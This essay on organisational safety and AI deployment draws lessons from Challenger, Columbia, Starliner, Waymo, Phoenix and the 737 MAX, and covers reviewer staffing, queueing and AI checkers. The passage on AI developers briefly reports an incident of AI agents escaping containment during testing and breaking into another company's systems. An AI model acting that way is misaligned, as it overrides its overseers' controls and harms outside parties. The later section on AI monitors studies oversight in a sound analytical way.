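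Imagine an employee who checks each letter an AI model drafts against the customer's file. The first 200 letters contain no mistakes. When the number of letters doubles, the employee starts checking only the ones that look odd, and this works for weeks. The manager sees the higher output and makes it the new target, so the employee no longer has time to check a letter fully even when that seems necessary. Meanwhile, the team that posts the letters drops its own check because it believes somebody has compared every letter with the file.

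Hollnagel mainly argues that the same shortcuts also produce most successful work. People usually call a shortcut an error only after it has gone wrong. Banning all shortcuts would stop the work, so it is more practical for managers to decide which checks nobody may shorten and give people enough time to do them.

In a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a group's standards can slip without the group noticing, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. It begins when equipment behaves in a way its design does not allow. Engineers examine the fault, find a reason to think it tolerable and approve the next flight. That flight succeeds, so they treat the fault as normal at the next review. A slightly worse instance then looks like a small change from last time, although it is a large departure from the original design. A deadline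 speeds this up because engineers can accept a fault in one meeting, while finding its cause may take months.

This account does not require anyone to be reckless. Barkett and colleagues stress that the people who approved Challenger's launch were competent and sincerely believed that it was safe. Penalties may deter a manager who would knowingly approve a dangerous launch for money, but they are much less likely to help people who do not realise that their standard has changed.

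### Challenger and the burden of proof

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it.

NASA already knew the O-rings were a problem. Since December 1982 it had listed them as parts without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after inspectors found erosion in a secondary seal, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior managers responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. NASA held its formal readiness reviews on schedule, but there was nothing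 about the O-ring problem in the several inches of paperwork they produced.

On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the next morning would be unusually cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). That evening Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA by teleconference that the company advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

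The evidence was suggestive but limited. After the flight at 53°F, engineers had found a lot of black soot past one of the seals, a sign that hot gas had leaked. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. He could not quantify the danger when asked, and said the engineers had been trying to get better data since October.

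Mulloy rejected Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to discuss it privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they were making no progress. Thiokol's senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company's managers returned to the call and recommended a launch.

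Normally, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. On the night before the Challenger launch, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He recognised the reversal only several days later. Such a reversal changes the decision only when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait, but the Thiokol manager Allan McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the company decided the temperature data were inconclusive and therefore recommended a launch.

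The engineers could hardly have met the reversed standard of proving the launch unsafe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that they could not have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them held even on Challenger's last flight. A hospital sets its staff a similar task if it will delay an AI tool only when they can prove the tool unsafe, because they have little experience of how it fails in their hospital before it is in use.

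How much the schedule caused the reversal is less certain. NASA had called off a launch that day because of high winds, and Boisjoly felt that Thiokol's managers were under great pressure. However, he inferred this from the tone of the call, and Mason later said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to his thinking. Lund and Mason both remembered a calm, rational discussion. The commission put more weight on poor communication. The Marshall manager Stanley Reinartz had chosen not to pass Thiokol's concerns up to the programme's senior managers, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that those managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

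### Columbia and the February 2004 deadline

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds into the flight and hit the left wing. Columbia broke apart during re-entry sixteen days later, and its seven astronauts died.

The shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it did so on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures. Over two decades, NASA's staff came to treat the damage as routine maintenance between flights. Some flights came close to disaster. In 1988, debris from a booster tore a heat-resistant tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the shuttle's commander later said that the heat of re-entry might have burned through without it.

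In October 2002, foam came off Atlantis's tank and struck one of its boosters. Foam from the same area of another tank later damaged Columbia's wing. Managers had classified every earlier known loss from this area as an in-flight anomaly, which had to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. This time they only asked for a study, due after the next flight. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's planned return.

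At the readiness review for the next flight, a manager used slides to argue that the foam was safe because it had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known foam losses from this part of the tank. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each flight had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of 112 safe flights in a row would still be about one in three. The three flights with known losses are more relevant, but they are even weaker evidence. If each such loss had a one-in-three chance of destroying the shuttle, all three flights would still end safely about 30% of the time.

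NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The accident board found seven such losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten. NASA had not noticed two of the seven until the board asked it to look through its images again.

The deadline behind these decisions was 19 February 2004, when NASA planned to launch a section of the space station called Node 2. The station was late and over budget, and NASA wanted to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. By all accounts the date was realistic when managers approved it in 2001. Delays then used up the spare time, but NASA did not change the date. By late 2002, meeting it meant launching ten flights in less than 16 months. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. That December, the programme's best estimate for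 the launch was between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but NASA still kept the February target. The board concluded that managers were gradually taking on more risk to meet a date they would probably miss anyway.

Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the board agreed with the workforce. It found that the deadline influenced many decisions before Columbia's launch, but said only that it "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the two foam strikes. Besides the Node 2 deadline, the flight after the October strike had to bring home a space station crew who were approaching their 180-day limit in orbit.

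While Columbia was in orbit, engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of the wing, and senior managers declined to obtain them. Linda Ham, who led the team managing the mission, asked about the foam mainly because it might delay the next flight. In an email on 21 January, she wrote of the argument from the autumn review, "Rationale was lousy then and still is", though she had attended that review without objecting.

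Time also affected the choice of tools. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a mathematical model that gave quick answers. Its developers had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the engineers estimated this piece at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. More suitable software existed, but Boeing and NASA had not approved it because checking its results against tests would take time. A deploying organisation takes a similar risk if it tests an AI model on two-page letters and then lets staff use it on 500-page contracts.

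### Starliner's repeated launch dates

Columbia's managers had a fixed date more than a year away, whereas Starliner's launch was nearly always close and kept slipping. In his letter, Isaacman blames more than thirty scheduled launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". The investigators write in their executive summary, as quoted by SpaceQ, that "persistent proximity to launch" over several years limited the work on reducing risk and wore people out.

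Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, ten in December 2019 and three in May 2022. According to Isaacman, investigations of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as unexplained, and some got even the immediate cause wrong. When NASA launched two astronauts in 2024, it still did not fully understand the risk. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

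The three organisational root causes in the letter are NASA's light supervision of Boeing, Boeing's use of propulsion hardware outside the limits it had tested, and NASA's wish to keep two different spacecraft for carrying crews. Schedule pressure is not among them, though the wish for a second spacecraft probably made each delay harder to accept. Even unlimited time would not have given NASA the knowledge of the design that it lacked because of its hands-off contract.

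Nobody died on the Starliner flight, unlike on Challenger and Columbia. NASA brought the craft home empty in September 2024, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March. Managers can therefore refuse a risk even when their programme's future may depend on accepting it. But NASA's managers did not at first declare a mishap, although the cost was a hundred times the threshold for the most serious category. Isaacman attributes this partly to concern for the programme's reputation. NASA reclassified the flight as a mishap in that category in February 2026. Boeing told NASASpaceflight (2026) that it had made substantial progress on technical fixes and had changed its culture. Investigators have not yet established the root cause of the thruster failures.

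### The argument about AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that companies building frontier AI now work under conditions like those that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They describe four mechanisms:

- Production pressure: competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle. People who want to wait have to win the argument against those who want to release.
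- False assurance from past success: a company treats good test scores and an uneventful release as evidence that its methods are sound, and demands no more of its next, more capable model.
- Structural secrecy: safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate parts of the company, so a concern may never reach the person who decides, even if nobody hides it.
- Weakening of independent oversight: companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results, much as Boeing's employees did a large part of the regulator's certification work on the 737 MAX.

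If this is right, a company can complete every safety procedure and still become less safe. Challenger supports that possibility, since NASA held all its readiness reviews. Barkett and colleagues also claim that AI companies face all four mechanisms together, whereas each older case involved only one. That contrast is hard to accept because their own account of Challenger includes both schedule pressure and false assurance. The presidential commission also found that senior managers did not know about the O-ring waivers, which is an example of structural secrecy.

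Their evidence about AI companies is thinner than their evidence about the disasters. They cite safety researchers who resigned and said that their employers put products first, and note that several described standards slipping as one release after another caused no visible harm. These accounts deserve attention because the researchers saw the decisions being made, but people who resign in protest are not representative of staff. Barkett and colleagues also cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during testing and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that the hazard is real, but it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had gradually lowered its standards.

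Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They find "permanent and relentless rush work" across the information technology sector and warn that audits and documentation can become rituals that nobody has shown to make a system safer. But both papers draw on many of the same disasters, including Challenger and the 737 MAX, so their agreement adds little evidence.

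### Selected disasters and hindsight

One objection to these arguments is that they are based on disasters. Many organisations work to tight deadlines and tolerate known faults without ever having a serious accident, and nobody investigates those organisations as closely. The accident board itself said that ambitious schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because the records were unusually complete, and they accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure.

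Suppose that 90% of organisations heading for a serious accident have these mechanisms. If 15% of other organisations also have them, finding them in an AI company multiplies the odds that it is heading for a serious accident by six (90 ÷ 15). If 75% do, the odds rise by only a fifth (90 ÷ 75). These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but Rasmussen's model suggests that the share among other organisations is high, because nearly every organisation has limited money and busy staff.

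Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, from rail to health care. However, the review collected studies that applied the concept, so it cannot show how common the process is in organisations that stay safe. The Starliner case is slightly better evidence because nobody was hurt, but investigators studied it only because the thrusters failed.

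The objection weakens the prediction that AI companies will have a disaster much more than it weakens the case for precautions that take little effort. It makes sense for an organisation to write down, before the launch meeting, what evidence would justify going ahead, even if it doesn't know how often a reversed burden of proof leads to an accident. A long delay is far more burdensome, so justifying one would take better evidence about how likely an accident is.

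Hindsight also distorts how people judge accidents. Once people know that foam destroyed Columbia, every earlier foam strike looks like a warning, and they forget the hundreds of other faults that managers were tracking. Rasmussen observes that after any accident it is easy to find somebody who broke a rule, because breaking it was normal practice. Hindsight can distort testimony too, including the engineers' memories of how much pressure they felt.

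But some of the evidence dates from before the outcome was known, so hindsight cannot explain it. Thiokol's engineers advised against the launch the night before Challenger flew. NASA's managers put their doubts about the Node 2 date on a slide in December 2002, and Ham called the argument for flying with foam losses "lousy" while Columbia's crew were still alive. Hindsight may still exaggerate how clear the right decision was at the time, especially for Challenger, where the temperature data were mixed.

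A further difficulty is that AI has few settled standards. NASA's rules prohibited the tank from shedding foam, so anyone could see that NASA was breaking them. Barkett and colleagues argue that without a mature standard, whatever companies usually do becomes the standard. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test because there is no established norm from which to measure a departure.

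Companies' published safety policies are the best available substitute. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions. A company is probably learning if its rules change after new findings about safety, whereas normalisation is more likely if they loosen after a competitor's release. Timing alone would not distinguish the two, because competitors release models so often that almost any revision will closely follow a release. Researchers would also need to look at the reasons for each change, since a company may have good evidence that an early rule was too strict.

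A deploying organisation can ask the same question about its own checks. Suppose a clinic stops having a second person read its AI-written notes. If it first counted the errors that second readers caught and found almost none, it has learned something about the tool. But if it stopped because it was short of readers and no patient had yet been harmed, its reasoning is no better than the reasoning in the slides on foam.

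## Staffing a system that needs supervision

Staffing is the amount of attentive work that qualified people can do when a system needs it, so headcount is a poor guide to it. A company that lists twelve reviewers for its customer-service agent has no staffing at ten at night if three are on leave, two are still learning the job and the other seven work office hours. Timing also matters within a single task. At Penda Health, some clinicians wrote their notes too late for an alert to help.

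### How many reviewers a system needs

An organisation can make a first estimate from four quantities:

reviewers needed = actions per day × share sent for review × minutes per review ÷ attentive minutes per person

Suppose an agent handles 20,000 customer requests a day and passes 2% of them to a person, for example because the customer wants a large refund. That makes 400 cases, which take 2,400 minutes at six minutes each. If each reviewer can give 300 minutes of real attention a day, the organisation needs eight people.

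An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, so the estimate of 300 attentive minutes per person leaves three hours for breaks, meetings, messages and lapses in concentration. An organisation should measure its own figure, because the number of people needed is sensitive to it. At 240 attentive minutes each, the same cases would need ten people instead of eight. Staffing must also cover leave and sickness. If each person is away on a fifth of working days, the organisation must employ ten people to have eight at work on average.

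The share sent for review is harder to forecast because it depends on what customers ask and how the model behaves. If a model update raises the share from 2% to 4%, the organisation needs 16 reviewers the next morning, even though it has no more customers than before.

When there are too few reviewers, they may rush their work instead of falling behind. Four people could get through the 400 cases by spending three minutes on each, and their manager would see no backlog. To detect rushed reviews, the manager could include some cases with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch.

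### Why queues form before reviewers are fully busy

Even eight attentive reviewers would be too few in practice, because the estimate matches average work to average capacity and leaves no spare time. Cases arrive unevenly, and a team with no spare time cannot catch up after a busy spell.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average. The load is the share of the reviewer's attentive time that the cases take up. The average wait before a review begins is then:

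average wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

| Load | Wait, in review times | Wait if a review takes six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 1 hour 54 minutes |

Raising the reviewer's load from 80% to 95% gets about a fifth more work done but makes each case wait almost five times as long. A manager who looks only at how busy people are will probably see the reviewer's spare time as waste.

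Waits are much shorter when a team shares one queue, because a case waits only if everybody is busy. If ten reviewers shared the 400 cases, their load would be 80%, and the standard version of the model for several reviewers gives an average wait of just over a minute. The estimate assumes that any reviewer can take any case. If only one of the ten understands tax refunds, those cases have to wait whenever that person is busy, even if the other nine are free.

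Hiring takes months, but an organisation can limit the volume of work straight away. With five trained reviewers and a target load of 80%, it could let the agent handle 10,000 requests a day and raise the limit as more reviewers finish their training.

Both versions of the model assume that cases arrive independently. This is often wrong for AI, because thousands of copies of an agent may run the same AI model and meet the same problem at once. Suppose the ten reviewers can clear 100 cases an hour and 80 normally arrive. A fault then raises arrivals to 320 an hour for two hours. By the end, 440 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait more than four hours. Once arrivals return to normal, the team can reduce the backlog by only 20 cases an hour, so clearing it takes another 22 hours of attentive work, or more than four working days.

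### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge like this in December 2025. Its cars are more specialised than AI systems that draft letters or write code, but they too refer some decisions to people, in this case remote staff.

On 20 December, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

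More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a city hearing the following March. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, so they had trouble reaching the company about cars in their way.

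Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. But in a large blackout, every car in the area reaches dark traffic signals at about the same time, so a larger fleet sends more confirmation requests at once. Waymo had not adjusted the checks to the size of its fleet.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He seems right about the cause, although Waymo's remedy included reprogramming the cars to account for regional outages and cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also gave hotline staff more training and began to sort operational problems by priority.

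These changes reduce or reorder the demand for remote staff. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Waymo has enough of them, because at the hearing it declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase capacity. Even with the ratio, they would need to know how often cars request help. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. A rehearsal in which much of the fleet requests help at once would be better proof than a staffing figure.

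More staff might not have cleared the streets quickly either. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate request.

One car can sensibly stop and wait if somebody answers within seconds, but hundreds of cars stopped in traffic lanes are dangerous. Organisations that use agents need to decide in advance what an agent should do while it waits for a person. Holding a refund until morning does little harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable.

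### Phoenix: cutting staff before the software works

Unlike Waymo, which was short of staff on an exceptional day, the Canadian government left itself short of staff on ordinary days. In 2009 it began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The new payroll system, Phoenix, was conventional software, but its managers assumed, as is now common in AI projects, that it would make each worker so productive that the organisation would need far fewer of them.

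The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes the government's plan to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year, mostly by cutting about 1,200 posts for pay advisers, who process pay and correct mistakes. A single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, would replace them with 550 posts, including 460 for advisers. Each adviser had handled an average of 184 employees' files. Managers expected this to rise to 200 at the new centre and to at least 400 with Phoenix.

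By July 2015, months before the launch, managers knew that each adviser in Miramichi could handle only about 150 files. Many experienced advisers had not moved there, so much of the centre's staff was new to the job. The centre could handle about 69,000 files but already had 92,000, and unprocessed pay requests were piling up. Managers then transferred another 92,000 files without hiring more advisers or lowering their expectations. At 150 files each, handling all 184,000 would have taken more than 1,200 advisers, over two and a half times as many as the centre had.

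The software launched without many of its planned labour-saving features. To stay within budget, the executives in charge had removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay processing and the automatic calculation of some temporary pay rises. In June 2015 they also cancelled a trial in one department because the software had major defects and rescheduling the trial would have delayed the launch.

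Two weeks before the launch, the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simpler and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives went ahead without considering this advice. Running both systems would have made payroll safer but would probably have taken more of the advisers' time, which the centre no longer had to spare.

Phoenix went live in February and April 2016. About 30% of employees had errors in their pay that April, and 51% did a year later. By June 2017, more than 494,500 pay requests were outstanding, and the government had overpaid or underpaid its staff by more than $520 million in total.

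The audit cannot separate the effect of the staff cuts from that of the defective software. The auditors also did not examine the events that led to the centralisation. But the backlog was growing before anyone used Phoenix, so the software cannot have started it.

Each extra year of keeping the advisers' old posts would have used up some or all of the expected saving, and much of that money would have been wasted if Phoenix had worked as planned. But a government can cut posts a year later if it keeps advisers too long, while it may not be able to get their experience back if it lets them go too early. It is therefore safer to reduce staff only after the new system has measurably reduced their work.

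### Unfilled posts at the Pentagon

A large organisation also needs people who write the rules for using AI, advise project teams and make sure somebody monitors each system. In the US Defense Department, the Responsible AI Division is responsible for part of this work, but it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, the division and the rest of the chief AI officer's staff provide guidance, and the military services and defence agencies apply it to their own systems. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. The division's three people were therefore not supervising these systems, but they were among the few people a project team could ask for help.

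Military Times, citing the audit, reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026. A working council, in which the division and the services were supposed to resolve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. During those months, four parts of the department had difficulties that more collaboration could have helped with. The council has resumed, but GAO found that it still had no charter defining its members' duties or how often they should meet.

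Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the chief AI officer's organisation was restructuring. The department accepted a recommendation to address the shortage, but had not done so by 22 October, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

The shortage is part of a wider problem. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* that the department lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects. In an earlier audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. Without that information, the department cannot tell how many more people with AI skills it needs. In September 2025, GAO still considered its recommendations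 on this unfinished.

For the 2026 audit, GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects whose tasks included identifying targets and processing surveillance. The table shows three of the answers, as KJZZ reported them.

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI principles | 4 |
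| The official did not know whether the system would be continuously monitored after deployment | 3 |

The answers about monitoring matter most for staffing. If the people developing a system do not know whether anyone will monitor it, they are unlikely to have arranged the posts, shifts and budget for it. A "don't know" answer does not rule out monitoring, because some of the projects were at an early stage and a colleague may have known the answer. The finding about risks is more reassuring than it looks, because a team has to examine its system to find any.

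The survey covered ten selected projects, so it cannot show how common these gaps are across the department. It also did not test whether filling the division's posts would close them, although officials said more access to people who know the guidelines would help. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the principles, according to ExecutiveGov.

### A backlog of AI-found software flaws

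An AI system can also create work for people outside the organisation that runs it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in software. Much of this software is open source, and its maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check each reported flaw and fix the real ones.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the open-source flaws. On 2 November it stood as follows:

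| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Anthropic describes human review as the "rate limiting step". The security firms had examined only about one in six of the possible flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

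Critics count even fewer fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's two records did not match in September either, when the totals were 421 and 202.

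The backlog is growing by either count of patches. Between early September and 2 November, Anthropic's models found another 11,813 possible flaws. Over the same period, the higher count of patches rose by 208, or one for every 57 new findings, and the lower count by 15. Some findings are mistaken or trivial and don't need a patch, but somebody has to identify them.

Waiting can create further work. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in those two months. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report or fix the flaw first. Some of the sudden rise may come from record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches.

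In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own software and check the results themselves. This shortens the queue for Anthropic's reviewers by moving the checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The other nine still awaited a verdict. By contrast, the security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, although that figure includes real bugs that a project is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers cannot normally reach the code. Results from one project cannot establish the scanner's general accuracy, but Stenberg still had to spend time on the 19 false reports.

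Companies with their own security teams seem to have coped better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches. Both companies employ people who know their code well to fix its flaws. However, Anthropic chose both as examples of success, so they do not show how the average company fared.

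Slow repairs do not always cause harm. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. The flaws also existed before AI found them, and a maintainer with a long list of real problems is in some ways better off than one who doesn't know about them. But a maintainer who has to read 19 false reports has less time for a serious one. Techzine reported that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May. Anthropic could also help by sending the most serious reports first, if it can tell which those are.

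### Whether AI can do the supervising

If people are too slow to check everything, another AI model could do most of the checking. Developers already use models to monitor their own agents, and an AI checker can run overnight and take on extra cases within minutes.

In the customer-service example, suppose an AI checker examines the 400 cases that would have gone to people and clears 300 of them. Reviewers handle the other 100, plus a random tenth of the cleared cases to make sure the checker is working. At six minutes each, those 130 cases a day take 780 minutes, so three reviewers could do the work of eight.

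This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the checker will clear the easy cases first. The six-minute average could come from 300 easy cases at three minutes each and 100 hard ones at 15. The reviewers would then spend 1,500 minutes on the hard cases and 90 on the sample, which would take six people. The organisation would still save two posts, but a manager who had used the old average to plan the cuts would have kept only three people.

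The random sample also catches few mistakes. If the checker wrongly clears two serious errors a day, reviewers who read a tenth of the cleared cases will miss both on about four days out of five. Over 20 working days they would find about four of the 40 errors. That may be enough to warn managers that the checker is unreliable, but the other 36 or so would reach customers. Where a single error can do serious harm, people may need to review every case of that type, even if the checker is usually right.

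An AI checker also offers less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent, which is more likely when both run on the same model. In an unusual event, the checker may refer far more cases to people than normal. An organisation that has cut its team to the size it needs on ordinary days could then face a surge like Waymo's.

Current models seem better at recognising software flaws than at judging how much they matter. The security firms' reviews show that the models are often right that a bug exists. But among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the maintainers are right, sorting by Claude's ratings would make the urgent pile nearly twice as long as it should be. Garrity suggests that expert-written instructions might improve the ratings. Newer models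 may also narrow the gap, though severity depends partly on how people use the software, which the code alone may not reveal.

Some products are also designed so that a person makes the final decision. Anthropic sells a service that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, but a person must review and approve each one, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. AI saves the time needed to find the flaw and draft the patch, but the reviewer still has to understand the change and judge whether it could break something else. If patches arrive faster than reviewers can read them, reviewers may start approving them without properly checking them.

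Besides checking a system's answers, people have to deal with the consequences when it fails. After the blackout, people had to fetch stranded cars, and after Phoenix's mistakes, employees needed someone to correct their pay. Organisations can easily leave such work out of a staffing plan because there is almost none of it when the system performs well.

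## Training people before launch

A company with enough reviewers for its AI agent can still miss most of the agent's mistakes if the reviewers have learned only which buttons to press. "Training" can mean at least four things, which the table illustrates for someone who reviews refunds issued by a customer-service agent. The first takes an afternoon and the others take longer, so companies that launch in a hurry tend to provide only the first.

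| What training provides | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the interface | The reviewer can find the agent's log and pause the agent | Ask the reviewer to do both without help |
| Knowledge of how the system fails | The reviewer knows that the agent often misreads orders with two delivery addresses | Show new cases and ask which ones the agent will probably get wrong |
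| Practised response to failure | The reviewer spots a wrong refund, stops the agent and reverses the payment | Plant a wrong refund in an ordinary shift and time the response |
| Skill kept current | The reviewer can still decide a refund without the agent | Switch the agent off for some cases every few months and compare the results with those from before launch |

An attendance record measures none of these. The last test also needs a pre-launch result, because once everyone uses the agent, managers cannot measure how well staff worked without it.

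Written guidance is no substitute for training. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI in the UK. Several said that council staff were putting internal case notes into public chatbots, sometimes secretly, although national guidance had told civil servants never to enter sensitive information. One interviewee said their council had more than a thousand ChatGPT users a month. The interviews cannot show how common this is nationally, but they suggest that some people start using AI before their employer has offered any training.

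### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. A single faulty sensor could activate it at the wrong time.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that airlines had flown for half a century. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* explains that it would be cheaper to operate and easier to sell if pilots could move to it without extra simulator sessions. Boeing therefore made "Level B" training, which needs no flight simulator, a design objective, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Engineers usually design a machine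 and then work out what its operators need to learn. Boeing reversed that order, so any new feature that required simulator practice became a commercial problem.

MCAS was such a feature. The committee found that Boeing planned to downplay it, and that pilots did not know about it because their material no longer mentioned it. Boeing assumed that pilots would react correctly to a malfunction in about four seconds, in line with federal guidelines, but one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator. The company was not required to share this result with the regulator or its customers, and did not, Business Jet Traveler reported. Boeing learned during development that pilots might be slow to recognise the problem, but it changed neither the design nor the training, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During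 MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

The pilots were familiar with the interface, since the MAX was meant to feel like the 737s they already flew. But they did not know that MCAS existed and had not practised dealing with it. Their familiarity may even have made the fault harder to diagnose, because they had good reason to expect the aircraft to behave like earlier 737s.

Training was only part of the problem. An alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet, and even a well-trained crew may struggle if the design leaves them only a few seconds to identify an unfamiliar fault. Organisations that use AI agents have a similar choice between training reviewers to catch a dangerous action and removing the agent's permission to perform it. Removing the permission is more reliable, but the agent then can't perform the action even when it would be useful.

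Democratic majority staff wrote the committee's report. Boeing and the regulator both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee did not really dispute this. It argued that the rules were inadequate if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months.

Boeing gained from a low estimate of how much training pilots needed. A company that sells an AI tool gains in the same way when it advertises that staff can start without a course. A buyer can test that claim by having a few employees use the tool on old cases, introducing a fault without warning and timing how long they take to notice. Boeing had a useful result of this kind from its test pilot.

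### Doctors who had taken a course

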